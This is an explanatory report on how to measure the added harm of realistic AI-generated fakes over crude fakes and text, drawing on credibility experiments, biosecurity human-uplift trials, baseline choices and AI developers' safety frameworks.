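# Measuring how much harm realistic fakes add beyond crude fakes and text

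## Crude fakes, realistic fakes and the question of added harm

Deceptive media is any text, picture, recording or video that someone uses to make others believe something false. Most of it needs no advanced technology. People have long passed off old photographs as new, staged scenes for the camera, cut interviews to change their meaning and written falsehoods. Machine-learning tools can now also generate video, audio and images of events that never happened, and viewers often cannot tell the best of these from genuine recordings.

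The total harm these realistic fakes do can be much greater than the harm they add beyond what cruder methods would have done anyway. A convincing fake video that misleads a hundred thousand people may add very little harm if a false caption under an old photograph would have misled nearly all of them, but it may add a great deal if nobody would have believed the caption.

### One false claim in four forms

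Suppose someone wants the public to believe, falsely, that a country's finance minister is about to freeze household savings. They could do this in at least four ways.

- They can write a post stating that the minister announced the freeze this morning.
- They can take genuine footage of a queue outside a bank, years old and from another country, and caption it as the capital today. This is decontextualised media: authentic, unaltered footage or images with a false caption or setting.
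- They can take a real interview in which the minister said "we will not freeze savings" and cut the word "not". This is a cheap fake: misleading media that someone makes with ordinary means such as cutting, slowing, re-dubbing or staging, without AI generation.
- They can have a machine-learning model produce the minister's face and voice announcing the freeze. This is a deepfake: video, audio or an image that someone generates or alters with machine learning to show something that did not happen.

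*We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a video of the Indian opposition politician Rahul Gandhi that was edited with jump cuts. The cuts turned a statement that Narendra Modi would not win the election into a statement that he would.

The term "cheap fake" comes from *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes* (Paris and Donovan, 2019), a report for the research institute Data & Society. They argued that successful deception had never depended on advanced processing technology. They used the term broadly, to include lookalike actors and relabelled footage of other events. *Beyond Credibility* (Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler, 2025) classifies relabelled footage separately, since nothing in the footage itself is false. The narrower usage is better for measurement because it distinguishes false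 captions from false footage.

The list ranks fakes by technique, with the deepfake at the top. Realism is how closely a fake resembles a genuine recording to the people who see or hear it, whatever technique made it. By that definition, the old footage of the bank queue is as realistic as a fake can be, and a clumsy deepfake may be less realistic than a careful cut. For example, Weikmann and colleagues tested videos of the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and found that viewers rated a deepfake from a phone app less credible than a simple re-edit.

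AI videos also vary in realism. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), untrained viewers tried to tell AI clips from real footage. They recognised 79% of the AI clips animated from a still image, but only 49% of those that extended footage beyond its original frame and 43% of those generated from a written description. They also mistook more than a third of the genuine clips for AI. A comparison between AI video and crude fakes will therefore give different results depending on which AI videos it includes.

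Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026), in *Is Seeing Believing?*, made a genuine recording look worse without using AI. They filmed a presenter explaining how viruses work, then laid a drifting, semi-transparent copy of the picture over the original. Average credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.8 on a seven-point scale. Of the 171 people who saw the ghosted version, 126 thought someone had digitally altered it, compared with 22 of the 162 who saw the untouched one. In a later experiment the same team gave the presenter a synthetic face and voice, and credibility fell from 6.2 to 5.6. A visual fault that involves no AI can therefore lower a video's credibility nearly as much as a flawed deepfake does. However, each condition rested on a single video, and the deepfake came from 2023 tools that rendered the face at only 256 by 256 pixels. A milder ghosting effect in another of the experiments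 also produced no clear drop below the untouched version.

### A difference between two worlds

The marginal uplift from realistic fakes is the harm expected when actors can make them minus the harm expected if the same actors had only the next best means, such as crude fakes or text. Only one of these situations ever exists, so an evaluator has to estimate the harm in the other.

People would still spread lies without realistic fakes. Someone who wanted to cause a run on the banks would use old footage or an edited interview instead. This is substitution, in which an actor who can't use one method uses another to reach the same end. The baseline is the alternative against which an evaluator measures uplift. It might be text, a crude fake or an existing AI tool.

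A similar concept in AI policy is marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a six-step framework based on the same concept. It also reviews research on seven kinds of misuse, including disinformation, and finds that most past studies had not clearly assessed marginal risk.

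Uplift is defined here as a difference, but people often report it as a ratio, and the two can leave opposite impressions. In an example with invented numbers, there are two false claims, one outlandish and one plausible, and 10,000 people see each version of each claim.

| Claim | Believers after a crude fake | Believers after a realistic fake | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlandish | 10 | 40 | 4.0 | 30 |
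| Plausible | 3,000 | 3,600 | 1.2 | 600 |

Realism misleads twenty times as many additional people with the plausible claim as with the outlandish one, even though it quadruples belief in the outlandish claim and raises belief in the plausible one by only a fifth. A headline that gave only these relative increases would be accurate but misleading.

Readers who get only the ratio have to guess the underlying figures. Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*, tested this on a live BBC news story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment. Some readers learned that eating mushrooms was associated with a 50% lower risk, others that the risk was 9 in 100 rather than 19 in 100. When the researchers asked the first group for the underlying risks, the median guesses were close, at 17 and 9 in 100. But individual guesses for the higher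 risk were off by 16 percentage points on average, compared with about 6 for people who had read the absolute figures and only had to remember them.

*Reporting of cluster randomised crossover trials*, an extension of the CONSORT standards for medical trials, recommends giving both ratios and absolute differences. Ratios tend to be more stable across settings with different base rates, which helps when applying a result from one population to another, but a ratio on its own can overstate an effect when the outcome is rare. It is an open question whether ratios for fakes are stable across settings, and in the invented table they are not.

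### Why realism might matter, and why it might not

The usual reason to expect realistic fakes to do more harm is the realism heuristic, the rule of thumb that what resembles the world is probably true. Sundar (2008) described it in *The MAIN Model*, as part of a theory of how people judge digital media. In the theory, features of a medium provide cues that trigger rules of thumb, which viewers use to judge credibility quickly. A written account leaves room for error and deceit, both when the writer puts events into words and when the reader interprets them, while video seems to show events directly. People therefore trust, in Sundar's words, "those things that we can see over those that we merely read about".

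Sundar considered the question open. Several studies had found that college-age participants judged text, alone or with pictures, more favourably than audio or video. Sundar suggested that newspapers had a reputation for stricter editing, and that news sites resembling newspapers benefited from it. Rich media can also distract people or seem showy and insubstantial to them.

A bigger gap for this question is that the heuristic compares video with text. As Weikmann and colleagues point out, the theory behind it cannot explain why one manipulated video should do better than another. Predicting the effect of polish from the heuristic requires assuming that a video's effect grows the more closely it resembles reality.

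The results from Wegmann and colleagues fit that assumption, though perhaps for a different reason. The team expected flaws to lower trust by making a video harder to process. Their deepfake did lower credibility, but viewers found it no harder to follow. Suspicion was a better predictor of trust, as people who thought someone had altered the video trusted it less, even when nobody had. If suspicion is what matters, realism helps a fake mainly by removing a reason for doubt. That gain is limited, because a perfect fake can be no more credible than a genuine recording of the same words. In the deepfake experiment, viewers rated the genuine recording about half a point more credible than the flawed fake. The script was accurate and uncontroversial, however, and the difference could be larger or smaller for a startling lie.

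The rival expectation is that fakes succeed mostly among people who already agree with them. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that people seek out information that fits their worldview and are less sceptical when they find it, a tendency psychologists call motivated reasoning. On this account, a jump cut or some video-game footage is enough for people who already agree, while even a flawless video leaves opponents unconvinced.

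The source may also matter more than the picture. Sundar's own theory includes one rule of thumb for trusting official authorities and another for following the crowd. In an experiment by Sundar and Clifford Nass, readers rated identical online news stories higher in quality when they thought other users, rather than news editors, had picked them.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to. Prior belief could explain most of the difference between people who accept a claim and people who reject it, while realism still persuades some people with no firm view. Marginal uplift concerns the people whom realism persuades, so a sceptic who thinks it is small has to show that there are few of them or that fakes seldom reach them. Kapoor and Narayanan expect additional misinformation to reach mainly a small group of partisans who already consume a lot of it, but they note that this reasoning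 may apply best to polarised countries with close races. It seems weaker for a rumour about frozen savings, which no party's supporters are especially inclined to believe.

### What a fake can change in its audience

An audience effect is the change a piece of media causes in people exposed to it, compared with people who were not. The term covers several kinds of change, which could all occur in a saver who watches the deepfake of the finance minister. Believability is whether the saver thinks the minister really said those words. Misperception is a false factual belief the saver holds after watching, here that a freeze is coming, whether or not they found the video believable. Persuasion is a change in attitudes or intended behaviour, such as losing trust in the minister or planning to withdraw money. Behaviour is what the saver then does, such as going to the bank.

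Each of these can occur without the others. Weikmann and colleagues argue that a credibility rating measures only a viewer's first judgement of a message. People can remember an image but forget where it came from, and even badly doctored photographs can produce false memories. The von der Leyen deepfake left viewers with a false belief about her despite its poor credibility ratings. Wegmann and colleagues found a weaker form of this pattern. People rated the synthetic presenter less credible but scored as well on a knowledge test afterwards, although the test covered accurate facts about viruses rather than false claims. Conversely, a saver who already expected a freeze may take the deepfake for genuine and change nothing.

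If crude and realistic fakes leave people with the same misperceptions, an experiment that measures only believability will overstate how much harm realism adds.

The effect on behaviour is the least certain. *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026) used 21 AI-generated videos and 21 human-made counterparts on everyday topics, and reports that people who overrate their ability to spot AI video also differ in their intentions to share. This is only an association, and it concerns intentions rather than actual sharing. Bengio and colleagues note that beliefs may shift less outside the laboratory than in experiments, because being wrong has more serious consequences and people may hear competing views.

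### Cost, speed and volume

Generative AI changes how people make fakes as well as how the fakes look. Production uplift is how much a tool improves what a person can make with a given amount of time, skill and money. A tool can provide large production uplift without changing the effect on the audience. For example, a novice might use it to make in ten minutes an edited clip that used to take an editor an afternoon, but viewers would still see the same clip.

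*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) distinguishes efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (the ability to go after more valuable and better-defended victims). With fakes, realism mainly affects efficacy, while lower cost mostly affects volume. Speed also affects volume, but it can make a single fake more effective too, for instance when a false announcement appears during a real banking outage, before anyone can deny it.

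Confusing the effect of realism with the effect of volume can badly distort an estimate. Suppose crude fakes mislead 10 in every 100 viewers and realistic ones mislead 12, and the AI tool that makes them realistic also doubles the audience. For every 100 original viewers, the number of people misled rises from 10 to 24. Realism alone would have added 2 and volume alone 10, while the other 2 result from the two changes occurring together. Attributing all 14 to realism would overstate its separate effect sevenfold.

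A doubled audience is itself a generous assumption. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that AI lowers the cost of making misinformation but not the cost of distributing it, and Bengio and colleagues likewise observe that distributing content often costs more than generating it. Ten times as many fakes may gain few extra viewers, because they compete for the same attention. But people may pass on a realistic fake more readily than a crude one. In that case, realism increases both the size of the audience and the proportion of it that is misled, and an experiment that shows each participant one video will miss the harm from the larger audience.

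## What biosecurity uplift trials can and cannot lend

Biosecurity researchers run randomised experiments, called human uplift trials, to measure how much an AI model helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work beyond what they could manage with a search engine. Much of the method carries over to fakes. But a biology trial can stop once participants have made something, while a trial of fakes also needs an audience, because a fake does little harm until people see it.

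### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people with little relevant skill and give them a task that stands in for part of a harmful project. They randomly assign each person to a control group with ordinary internet access or a treatment group with the same access plus AI. Assessors who do not know which group a participant was in then score the work, and the difference between the groups' results is the estimated uplift.

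Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI may also be more able or more motivated. The control group shows how many novices would have succeeded without AI. Blind scoring stops assessors who expect AI to help from marking AI users generously. Participants still know whether they have a chatbot, which may affect how hard they try.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) recommends tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete, because a task that most people finish unaided leaves little room for AI to help. In its trial, ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work tried to insert a gene into bacteria and make them produce a protein. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT finished, against one of the five with only the internet.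 After a second attempt, the totals were four and three. That final difference could be one person's luck, and experts had also helped participants who got stuck.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a much larger trial for the research organisation Active Site, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, worked in a Massachusetts laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The 77 in the treatment group could use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet but not language models.

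The five tasks together modelled reverse genetics, the procedure for building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants had to measure small volumes accurately, keep human cells alive, assemble pieces of DNA, produce a common laboratory virus and measure a quantity of RNA. They received goals but no instructions, and chose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples and mixed the two groups' work together before laboratory staff tested it.

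The main outcome was completion of the three central tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it.

This task was too hard for nearly everybody, whereas the Los Alamos task was too easy for its control group. Nine successes were too few to show whether the models helped. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had predicted 12% and 27%. Because the control group succeeded so rarely, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

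Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with about an 86% probability of some benefit. A modest benefit seems likely, no benefit remains possible, and a benefit much above 2.6-fold looks unlikely for those models and those users. Because the team chose this analysis after the trial, it deserves less weight than the planned comparison would have had if there had been more successes.

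Partial progress was more informative than final success. At 21 of the 22 monitored steps, a larger share of the treatment group succeeded. In cell culture, 69% of people with models succeeded against 55% without, and they did so about six days sooner. In DNA assembly, the models often supplied wrong sequences and reagents. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because manual techniques are easier to learn by watching someone do them.

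### A larger gain on the computer

The same generation of models helped novices far more with biology problems done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and computing tasks from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. They report that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet.

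That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the number of right answers per wrong answer in each group. Accuracy rose roughly 3.5-fold, from about 5% to just over 17%. The design was also looser than Active Site's. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, and the other 47 mostly did one task each in a single condition. The researchers told people in the control condition not to use language models and logged all use of their own platform, but they could not rule out that people used models elsewhere.

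The gain was three and a half times in written tests and 1.4 times in the laboratory, but the evidence for a gap that large is weaker than it looks. If the control accuracy was 5%, the bottom of Zhang and colleagues' interval corresponds to a ratio of about 2.4, which is inside the interval from the laboratory trial. The two studies also used different people and tasks. There are still good reasons to expect a gap. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions in technical language, while a novice in a laboratory may not know what to ask or recognise a wrong answer.

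*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) treats this as a problem of construct validity, meaning whether a score measures what the researcher cares about or only something easy to mark. Its 33 guidelines, grouped under five principles, are drawn from fields with longer experience of such trials.

Research on fakes has at least two easily measured proxies of this kind. One is rated visual quality, but a viewer may find a clip of the finance minister sharp and natural and still think no minister would say such a thing. The other is detection accuracy, or how often people can tell fakes from genuine recordings when asked to. People scrolling through a feed aren't asked to, so a detection test may understate how many of them a fake would fool. It could also overstate the harm, because someone who takes a clip for genuine may already have believed the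 claim or may soon read a denial. The error could therefore go either way for fakes, whereas the proxy in biology probably exaggerates uplift.

### Makers and audiences

In a biology trial, researchers measure how well participants can make a biological agent such as a virus. They don't need to test whether viruses can infect people, because that is already known. With fakes, the main uncertainty is whether the finished product causes harm. An evaluator therefore has to measure both the production uplift for people who make fakes and the audience effect on people who see them.

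An invented example shows why one quantity cannot be used in place of the other. Suppose that 5 of every 100 novices who want to spread the savings rumour can make a convincing video without AI, and 50 can make one with it. The rest post the old photograph of a bank queue, which misleads 10% of the people who see it. Every post reaches the same number of people.

| Viewers whom the video misleads | Average misled per post, without AI | Average misled per post, with AI | Added by AI |
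|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 0 points |
| 12% | 10.1% | 11.0% | 0.9 points |
| 30% | 11.0% | 20.0% | 9.0 points |

Production uplift is tenfold in every row, but the harm that AI adds ranges from zero to nine percentage points, depending only on how much better the video works than the photograph. A trial that measured only production would get the same large result in every row.

The opposite mistake would be to credit AI with the whole difference if an experiment found, say, that convincing videos mislead 30% of viewers and captioned photographs 10%. A film studio or a well-funded intelligence service could perhaps make the convincing video without AI. For such actors, production uplift in quality may be close to zero, though AI could still save them time and money.

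The two fields also differ in whose skill matters. Laboratory skill is hard to pass on, so each additional novice who acquires it adds to the danger. A finished video is easy to copy, so if one skilled person makes a convincing clip of a minister, thousands of unskilled people can repost it. The average novice's success rate therefore matters less for widely shared political fakes than for fakes aimed at a single target, such as a classmate or an employee who handles payments, because each of those has to be made separately.

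### What the control group can find online

Internet access may help a control group more in a media trial than in a biology trial. A biology participant can find instructions, videos and forum posts online, but still has to do the work by hand. Someone who wants to mislead people about a bank run can quickly find genuine footage of queues outside banks and use it as it is, so a control group in a media trial may do well with almost no skill.

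Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in the one benchmark where AI did not help. They had given both groups the scientific paper that described the method, and the control group scored 58% while the group with language models scored 53%. A faulty prompt also affected that benchmark, so the result is only suggestive. But the researchers' explanation that participants had little left to search for once they had the key paper seems plausible. Giving a control group a good archive of old footage could similarly narrow the gap.

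Keeping AI out of the control group is already difficult in biology. Hong and colleagues blocked language models on participants' devices and on the network, including the AI summaries that appear above search results. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in the control group reported using AI tools occasionally, though excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Such contamination makes the groups more alike, which tends to hide real uplift. The 2026 guidelines recommend monitoring compliance and keeping the model version fixed throughout the study. Active Site did not keep the version fixed, and participants gained access to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 when these came out in August.

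A media trial has additional sources of contamination. A control participant who searches for a photograph of a bank queue may pick an AI-generated one without realising it. Many ordinary video editors also include machine-learning features, so researchers have to decide which to switch off. Removing background noise probably wouldn't affect the comparison, but cloning a voice would invalidate it.

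Researchers cannot shield the audience from deepfakes, because viewers in every condition have already seen AI video and heard warnings about it. Some now doubt genuine recordings as a result. If those doubts make a real interview with the minister less credible, they may also make a crude edit of that interview less convincing. An experiment run today can therefore estimate what realism adds in a world that already has deepfakes, but not how people would have reacted to crude fakes had deepfakes never existed.

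### Asking novices to make a fake

In *Can deepfakes be created by novice users?* (2023), Mehta, Jagatap and colleagues ran something close to a production trial. They gave university students two hours to make a video of a member of the research team saying, "Hello everyone, my name is Kevin and this is a Deepfake video". The students received about three hours of footage of Kevin and a short clip of another person speaking the sentence, and could use any tool they could find. Of the 39 participants, 9 (23.1%) produced a deepfake with both picture and sound.

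The team then invited the same students back, named two free tools for them to use and supplied tutorials. This time 17 of 29 (58.6%) succeeded. Finding the right software had evidently been a large part of the difficulty, but the students had also had two hours' practice, and those who returned may have been keener. Without a randomised comparison, nobody can say how much of the improvement came from the tools.

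Five examiners judged every video from both rounds to be fake. They knew that fakes might be present and examined picture and sound separately. With the sound off, they found no visible distortion in the second round's videos. The remaining faults were a voice only vaguely like Kevin's and lips slightly out of sync, which an inattentive viewer might have missed. But the best of the four detection algorithms scored one video at 7 on a scale where 100 means fake, after a student had adjusted the lip movements by hand in an ordinary video editor.

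The study shows that in 2023 some students with basic computing or visual-effects training could make a poor deepfake in an afternoon. It is weak evidence of what novices can do with current tools, and it does not estimate uplift because no participants were assigned to make the best possible crude fake.

In a trial that did estimate uplift, researchers might hire an actor to play a fictional finance minister, so that no real official is at risk, and record several hours of genuine interviews. They would give each novice they recruited the interviews, two working days and the equivalent of $100. All the novices would be allowed to use the internet and ordinary editing software, and a random half would also be allowed to use AI generators. Everyone would try to make people believe that the minister had announced a freeze on savings.

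Participants with AI should be free not to use it, because real actors add a new tool to the ones they already have. Active Site's treatment group kept the internet for the same reason. If many participants with AI still choose to edit an interview or caption a photograph, that is evidence of how useful the generators are.

Each participant submits their best piece, and the researchers separately record how many usable pieces that person made and how long they took, so that quality is measured apart from volume. Judges from the general public then see the submissions mixed with genuine clips and say whether they think the minister announced a freeze. Researchers can hide who made each clip, but not every sign of how it was made. In biology, by contrast, samples from the two groups look alike and a machine counts the cells. The judges' reactions to visible flaws are part of what a trial of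 fakes needs to measure.

The analysis has to include people who fail to finish, as Active Site's did. Suppose that 20 of every 100 novices without AI complete a clip, and each clip convinces 40% of judges. With AI, 60 of every 100 complete a clip, and each clip convinces 30% of judges. The average finished clip is less convincing with AI because AI helps weaker participants finish, so AI would seem to make fakes worse if we compared only finished clips. If we count unfinished clips as convincing no one, the average novice convinces 8% of judges without AI and 18% with it.

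Even a good production trial would not measure how the clips affect an audience. Judges who have to answer a question about a clip pay it more attention than most viewers would, and their answers measure only believability. Researchers could use the clips from both groups in an audience experiment, which would need its own, usually much larger, sample. Using those clips would also avoid a common weakness of audience research, in which the experimenter chooses both the polished fake and the crude one and may choose a weak example of either.

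### Rare catastrophes, frequent harms and thresholds

A successful biological attack would be rare but might kill thousands of people, so an upper limit on uplift can be more useful to a decision-maker than an average. Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to build biological weapons. The same standard would be useless for fakes, since nobody could ever rule out that a video generator will help someone mislead others.

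Most harm from fakes comes from many small incidents, so the average effect matters more than it does in biosecurity. If a thousand fakes reach 5,000 people each, an error of one percentage point in the audience effect changes the estimate by 50,000 people. An experiment can estimate that average reasonably well. The exceptions are events such as a single clip setting off a bank run. An average over ordinary clips and ordinary days gives little guidance about such events, and the problem looks more like the one in biosecurity.

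Neither field has an agreed threshold for how much uplift is too much. Hong and colleagues note that even biology lacks consensus on what counts as meaningful uplift for novices. Evaluators can partly address this by committing in advance to how they will interpret results. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities. It asks developers to state which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a capability of concern, what evidence would falsify their conclusions, and whether they registered those conditions beforehand. It also asks for details of any human comparison group and for notable disagreements over what the results mean.

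The standard covers chemical and biological benchmarks and gives only preliminary guidance on uplift trials, in an appendix, but these requests would suit a study of fakes equally well. Before collecting data, an evaluator might declare that an increase in false belief of under one percentage point is negligible and one above five points is serious. Those thresholds would depend partly on value judgements, and people could argue about them before knowing which side the results favoured.

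AI developers' frameworks offer little help with the choice. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation, which the company calls exploratory. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings "over the course of interactions with the model", reasonably resulting in severe harm. This wording fits a chatbot that persuades someone in conversation, but it fits a fake video poorly because the people who watch the video never interact with the model that made it.

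Google DeepMind (2026) describes a study that randomly assigned people to a baseline without AI or to an AI with varying instructions to steer them, then measured their attitudes and behaviour. The study directly measures how conversation affects an audience, not how media does. Google DeepMind also measures uplift for its misuse thresholds against a world without generative AI, which is only one of several possible baselines.

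OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three categories of dangerous capability and no longer includes persuasion. The company explained in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a societal and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

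OpenAI does address manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document it wrote to comply with Californian and EU rules, which lists influence operations and election interference among the risks it covers. The framework sets capability tiers for cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but none for manipulation, where OpenAI calls its approach exploratory. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release is often a better defence than testing a model beforehand. Its examples of severe harm include more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident, a threshold that thousands of small deceptions would never meet.

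The argument for monitoring has some force, because whether a fake does harm depends on who spreads it and who sees it, and a test before release shows neither. But monitoring cannot show what the same people would have done without the model, whereas a control group can.

The EU requires more on paper, through a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code's safety chapter must always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. They have to analyse how likely and how severe harmful manipulation is, decide whether that level of risk is acceptable, and reduce it if not. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) limits the chapter to general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, so it would not cover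 a specialised video generator outside that class.

According to CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency*, the Commission's AI Office discussed with the code's signatories in July 2026 how information about real-world use could supplement pre-release tests. For fakes, this information would mostly help measure production, because a developer can see what people make with its model, but the audience is usually on another company's platform.

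## Choosing the harm and the comparison

Before collecting data, an evaluator has to decide which harm to count and what to compare the fake with. These decisions can affect the conclusion more than the data do. The same fabricated clip can seem to do great harm or almost none, depending on whether it is compared with no message at all, a written lie or a clip from last year's video generator.

### Six steps for one clip

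Suppose someone posts a fabricated video two days before an election for governor, in which a candidate withdraws because of illness. Supporters who believe it may not vote. An evaluator could apply the six-step framework of Kapoor and colleagues to this case. They designed it for AI models that anyone can download, and took the approach from computer security, where specialists work out who might attack a system, and how, before deciding what to protect.

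The evaluator first identifies the threat, including who would make the clip and how much time and money they have. A rival's supporter with a free afternoon has fewer alternatives than a consultant with a few thousand dollars. The evaluator then defines the harm just as specifically. Here, it is the number of the candidate's supporters who would have voted but stay home because of the claim. Counting everyone who believes the clip would give a higher number, because many people who believe it on Sunday will hear a denial before they vote on Tuesday.

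The next step is to estimate the existing risk, meaning the harm that false withdrawal claims would do without realistic fakes. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates such baselines from historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports, followed by expert review. An evaluator could look for past rumours that a candidate had quit. These rumours are probably easier to find than reliable figures for the votes lost because of them, so the estimate would be rough.

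The third factor is existing defences. The candidate can appear live within the hour, newspapers can report the denial, and platforms can label or remove the post. A prosecution might deter the next forger, but it would come too late to save votes in this election.

The evaluator turns to evidence of marginal risk only at the fourth step. Some of it could come from experiments that compare the clip with a cruder version. The rest concerns defences, because a new threat adds little risk if existing measures already stop it. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of email filters, which can catch a phishing message whether a person or an AI wrote it. With the withdrawal video, a fact-checker may be able to expose a re-edited interview by finding the original, but a fully generated clip has no original. The generated clip could therefore do more harm even if viewers found the two equally convincing.

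The fifth step is to ask how easily people could build new defences. Before the election, the campaigns could give local broadcasters a phone number for checking any dramatic announcement. This would cost little and would help against both crude and realistic clips, whereas software that detects generated video would help only against the AI-generated ones. An estimate that ignores such responses may hold only for the first election in which the new fakes appear.

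Finally, the evaluator states the uncertainties and assumptions. For example, the evaluator might assume that crude and realistic clips reach the same number of people, or that the tools will not improve before the vote. Readers who reject an assumption can then work out how the estimate would change.

### How earlier studies scored

Kapoor and colleagues chose one earlier study for each of seven kinds of misuse and scored it against the six steps. They judged that only the study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material covered every step clearly, and that four studies offered no evidence of marginal risk.

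One of those four was Musser's 2023 paper on disinformation, which showed that language models make propaganda cheaper to produce. Kapoor and colleagues objected that it did not examine whether the propaganda works, how much demand there is for it, or what it costs to distribute.

*Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), the study they chose for voice-cloning scams, did somewhat better. It received full marks for describing the threat and its assumptions and partial marks for the other four steps.

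Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that a low score does not make a study wrong. Some of the studies also had aims other than measuring uplift. Ovadya and Whittlestone, for example, wanted to help researchers discuss when and how to publish their work. The exercise covered one study per misuse, and the framework's designers did the scoring, so it shows what kind of evidence was missing better than it shows how common the gap was.

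When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework in preliminary analyses, they found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but considerable risk in the creation of sexual images of people without their consent.

### Six baselines for the same clip

The result of the fourth step depends on the baseline. In the table below, which uses invented numbers, 10,000 of the candidate's supporters see each version of the claim. The candidate loses 120 votes because of a new AI model's clip.

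| Baseline | Votes lost | Added by the new AI clip |
|---|---|---|
| No message | 0 | 120 |
| A text post announcing the withdrawal | 60 | 60 |
| Footage of the candidate conceding an earlier race, with a false caption | 90 | 30 |
| An interview cut from "people ask if I'm quitting this race" to "I'm quitting this race" | 100 | 20 |
| A staged video by a paid human forger | 118 | 2 |
| A clip from an AI tool that is already public | 115 | 5 |

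Comparing a realistic fake with no message measures the full effect of the lie, whatever form it takes. Comparing it with text measures the combined effect of using video and making that video realistic. Comparing it with the cut interview comes closest to isolating the effect of realism, because both clips seem to show the candidate saying the same thing. The old concession speech is fully realistic, but it fits the claim less exactly and someone may recognise it.

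In the row for the human forger, the video is about as realistic as the AI clip. The difference of two votes therefore means that anyone with enough money could already buy realism, and that AI mainly makes it cheaper, faster or easier to obtain. This difference doesn't show whether realism matters.

An evaluator also has to judge which alternatives people would use. In a hypothetical group of ten people who would make the AI clip if they could, five would cut the interview without AI, three would write a post and two would give up. The candidate would then lose an average of 68 votes per 10,000 supporters, so AI adds 52 lost votes. This is more than twice what AI adds when compared with the cut interview alone, because half of the group would not have used that method, the most harmful of the crude ones.

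### The ratchet problem

Comparing each new model only with existing AI tools can miss a large cumulative increase in harm. Under the thresholds suggested earlier, an increase in false belief is negligible below one percentage point and serious above five. If developers release seven video generators in succession, each adding 0.8 points over the best one available, every individual increase is negligible, but together they add 5.6 points, which is serious.

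*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* describes this problem for AI risks in general. A pre-AI baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by including only 2023 technology, while a post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. With a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this "risk creep".

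The word "ratchet" also fits because the steps are hard to reverse. Ovadya and Whittlestone used it in 2019 to describe access to synthetic media tools. They argued that once a tool is easy to use and people have found that misusing it benefits them, the misuse becomes much harder to address, because access to a technology generally cannot be undone.

The harm that realism alone can add is limited, because a fake can't be more realistic than a genuine recording. If a genuine recording would convince only four percentage points more viewers than a crude fake, no series of releases could add 5.6 points through realism. Harm could still grow as fakes became cheaper to make and more numerous.

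The total increase in risk isn't always the sum of the separate increases. The forum post *marginal risk is bs* gives a simple calculation in which ten companies each raise risk by 1% in a month and the total rises by 10%, though its author concedes that this overstates the increase. The overstatement would be large for ten nearly identical video generators, because a forger who has one gains little from the other nine.

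But a second model can add risk even when it is no better than the first. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, considered companies that relax their safeguards because a rival has released an equally capable model with weaker ones. They argue that the risk of misuse stays the same only if bad actors know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The last condition could easily fail with fakes, because a forger might combine one company's voice cloner with another's face animator to make a clip that neither tool could produce alone.

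### Release decisions and public policy

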